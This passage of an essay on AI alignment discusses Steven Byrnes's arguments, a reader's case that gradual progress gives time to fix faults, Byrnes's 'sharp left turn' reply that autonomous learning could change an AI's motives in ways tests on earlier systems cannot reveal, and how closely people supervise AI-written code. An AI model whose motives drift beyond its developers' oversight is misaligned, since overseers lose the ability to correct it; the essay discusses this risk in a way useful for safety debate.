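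Byrnes mentions another possibility, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like ours and then accept whatever those AIs decided after learning and reflection, much as people already leave the future to their children without knowing what the children will want. This would not require an attractor, because the developers would not have chosen a point for the system to return to. But they would still have to get the drives right at the start, and Byrnes doesn't think current training does this by default.

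#### Whether gradual progress would help

A reader of Byrnes's essay thought it had left out two reasons for hope. The first is that language models learn from millions of accounts of what people felt and wanted, along with court judgments and books of philosophy, whereas evolution gave humans a few crude drives. The second is that progress may be gradual. The reader cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the accuracy desired, so halving a model's errors takes about a million times as much computing. If each model is only slightly better than the last, methods that worked on one should mostly work on the next, and developers can fix what they missed.

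Byrnes answered that by the sharp left turn he meant a move to learning without people supplying bigger models or more data, not larger training runs. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and nobody gave them new training data. Language models, he said, had improved only because people kept supplying bigger models and more data. The move could take a couple of years and still be sharp enough to matter, and tests on systems that haven't made it can't show how it would affect their motives. The reader replied that they disagreed only slightly, but that in a world of continuous progress a turn with no warning at all would be surprising.

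Both could be right. Gradual change gives people time to look for warning signs, but looking helps only if faults appear early enough and people act on them.

### How closely people watch

Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, which suggests that developers already hand much of their own engineering to AI systems. But that figure doesn't measure how closely people supervise the work. Supervising could mean approving each experiment or reading a summary at the end of the week. Byrnes's first ground for optimism depends on the closer kind of supervision, because only someone who approves each experiment can reject a step before the system builds several more on top of it.
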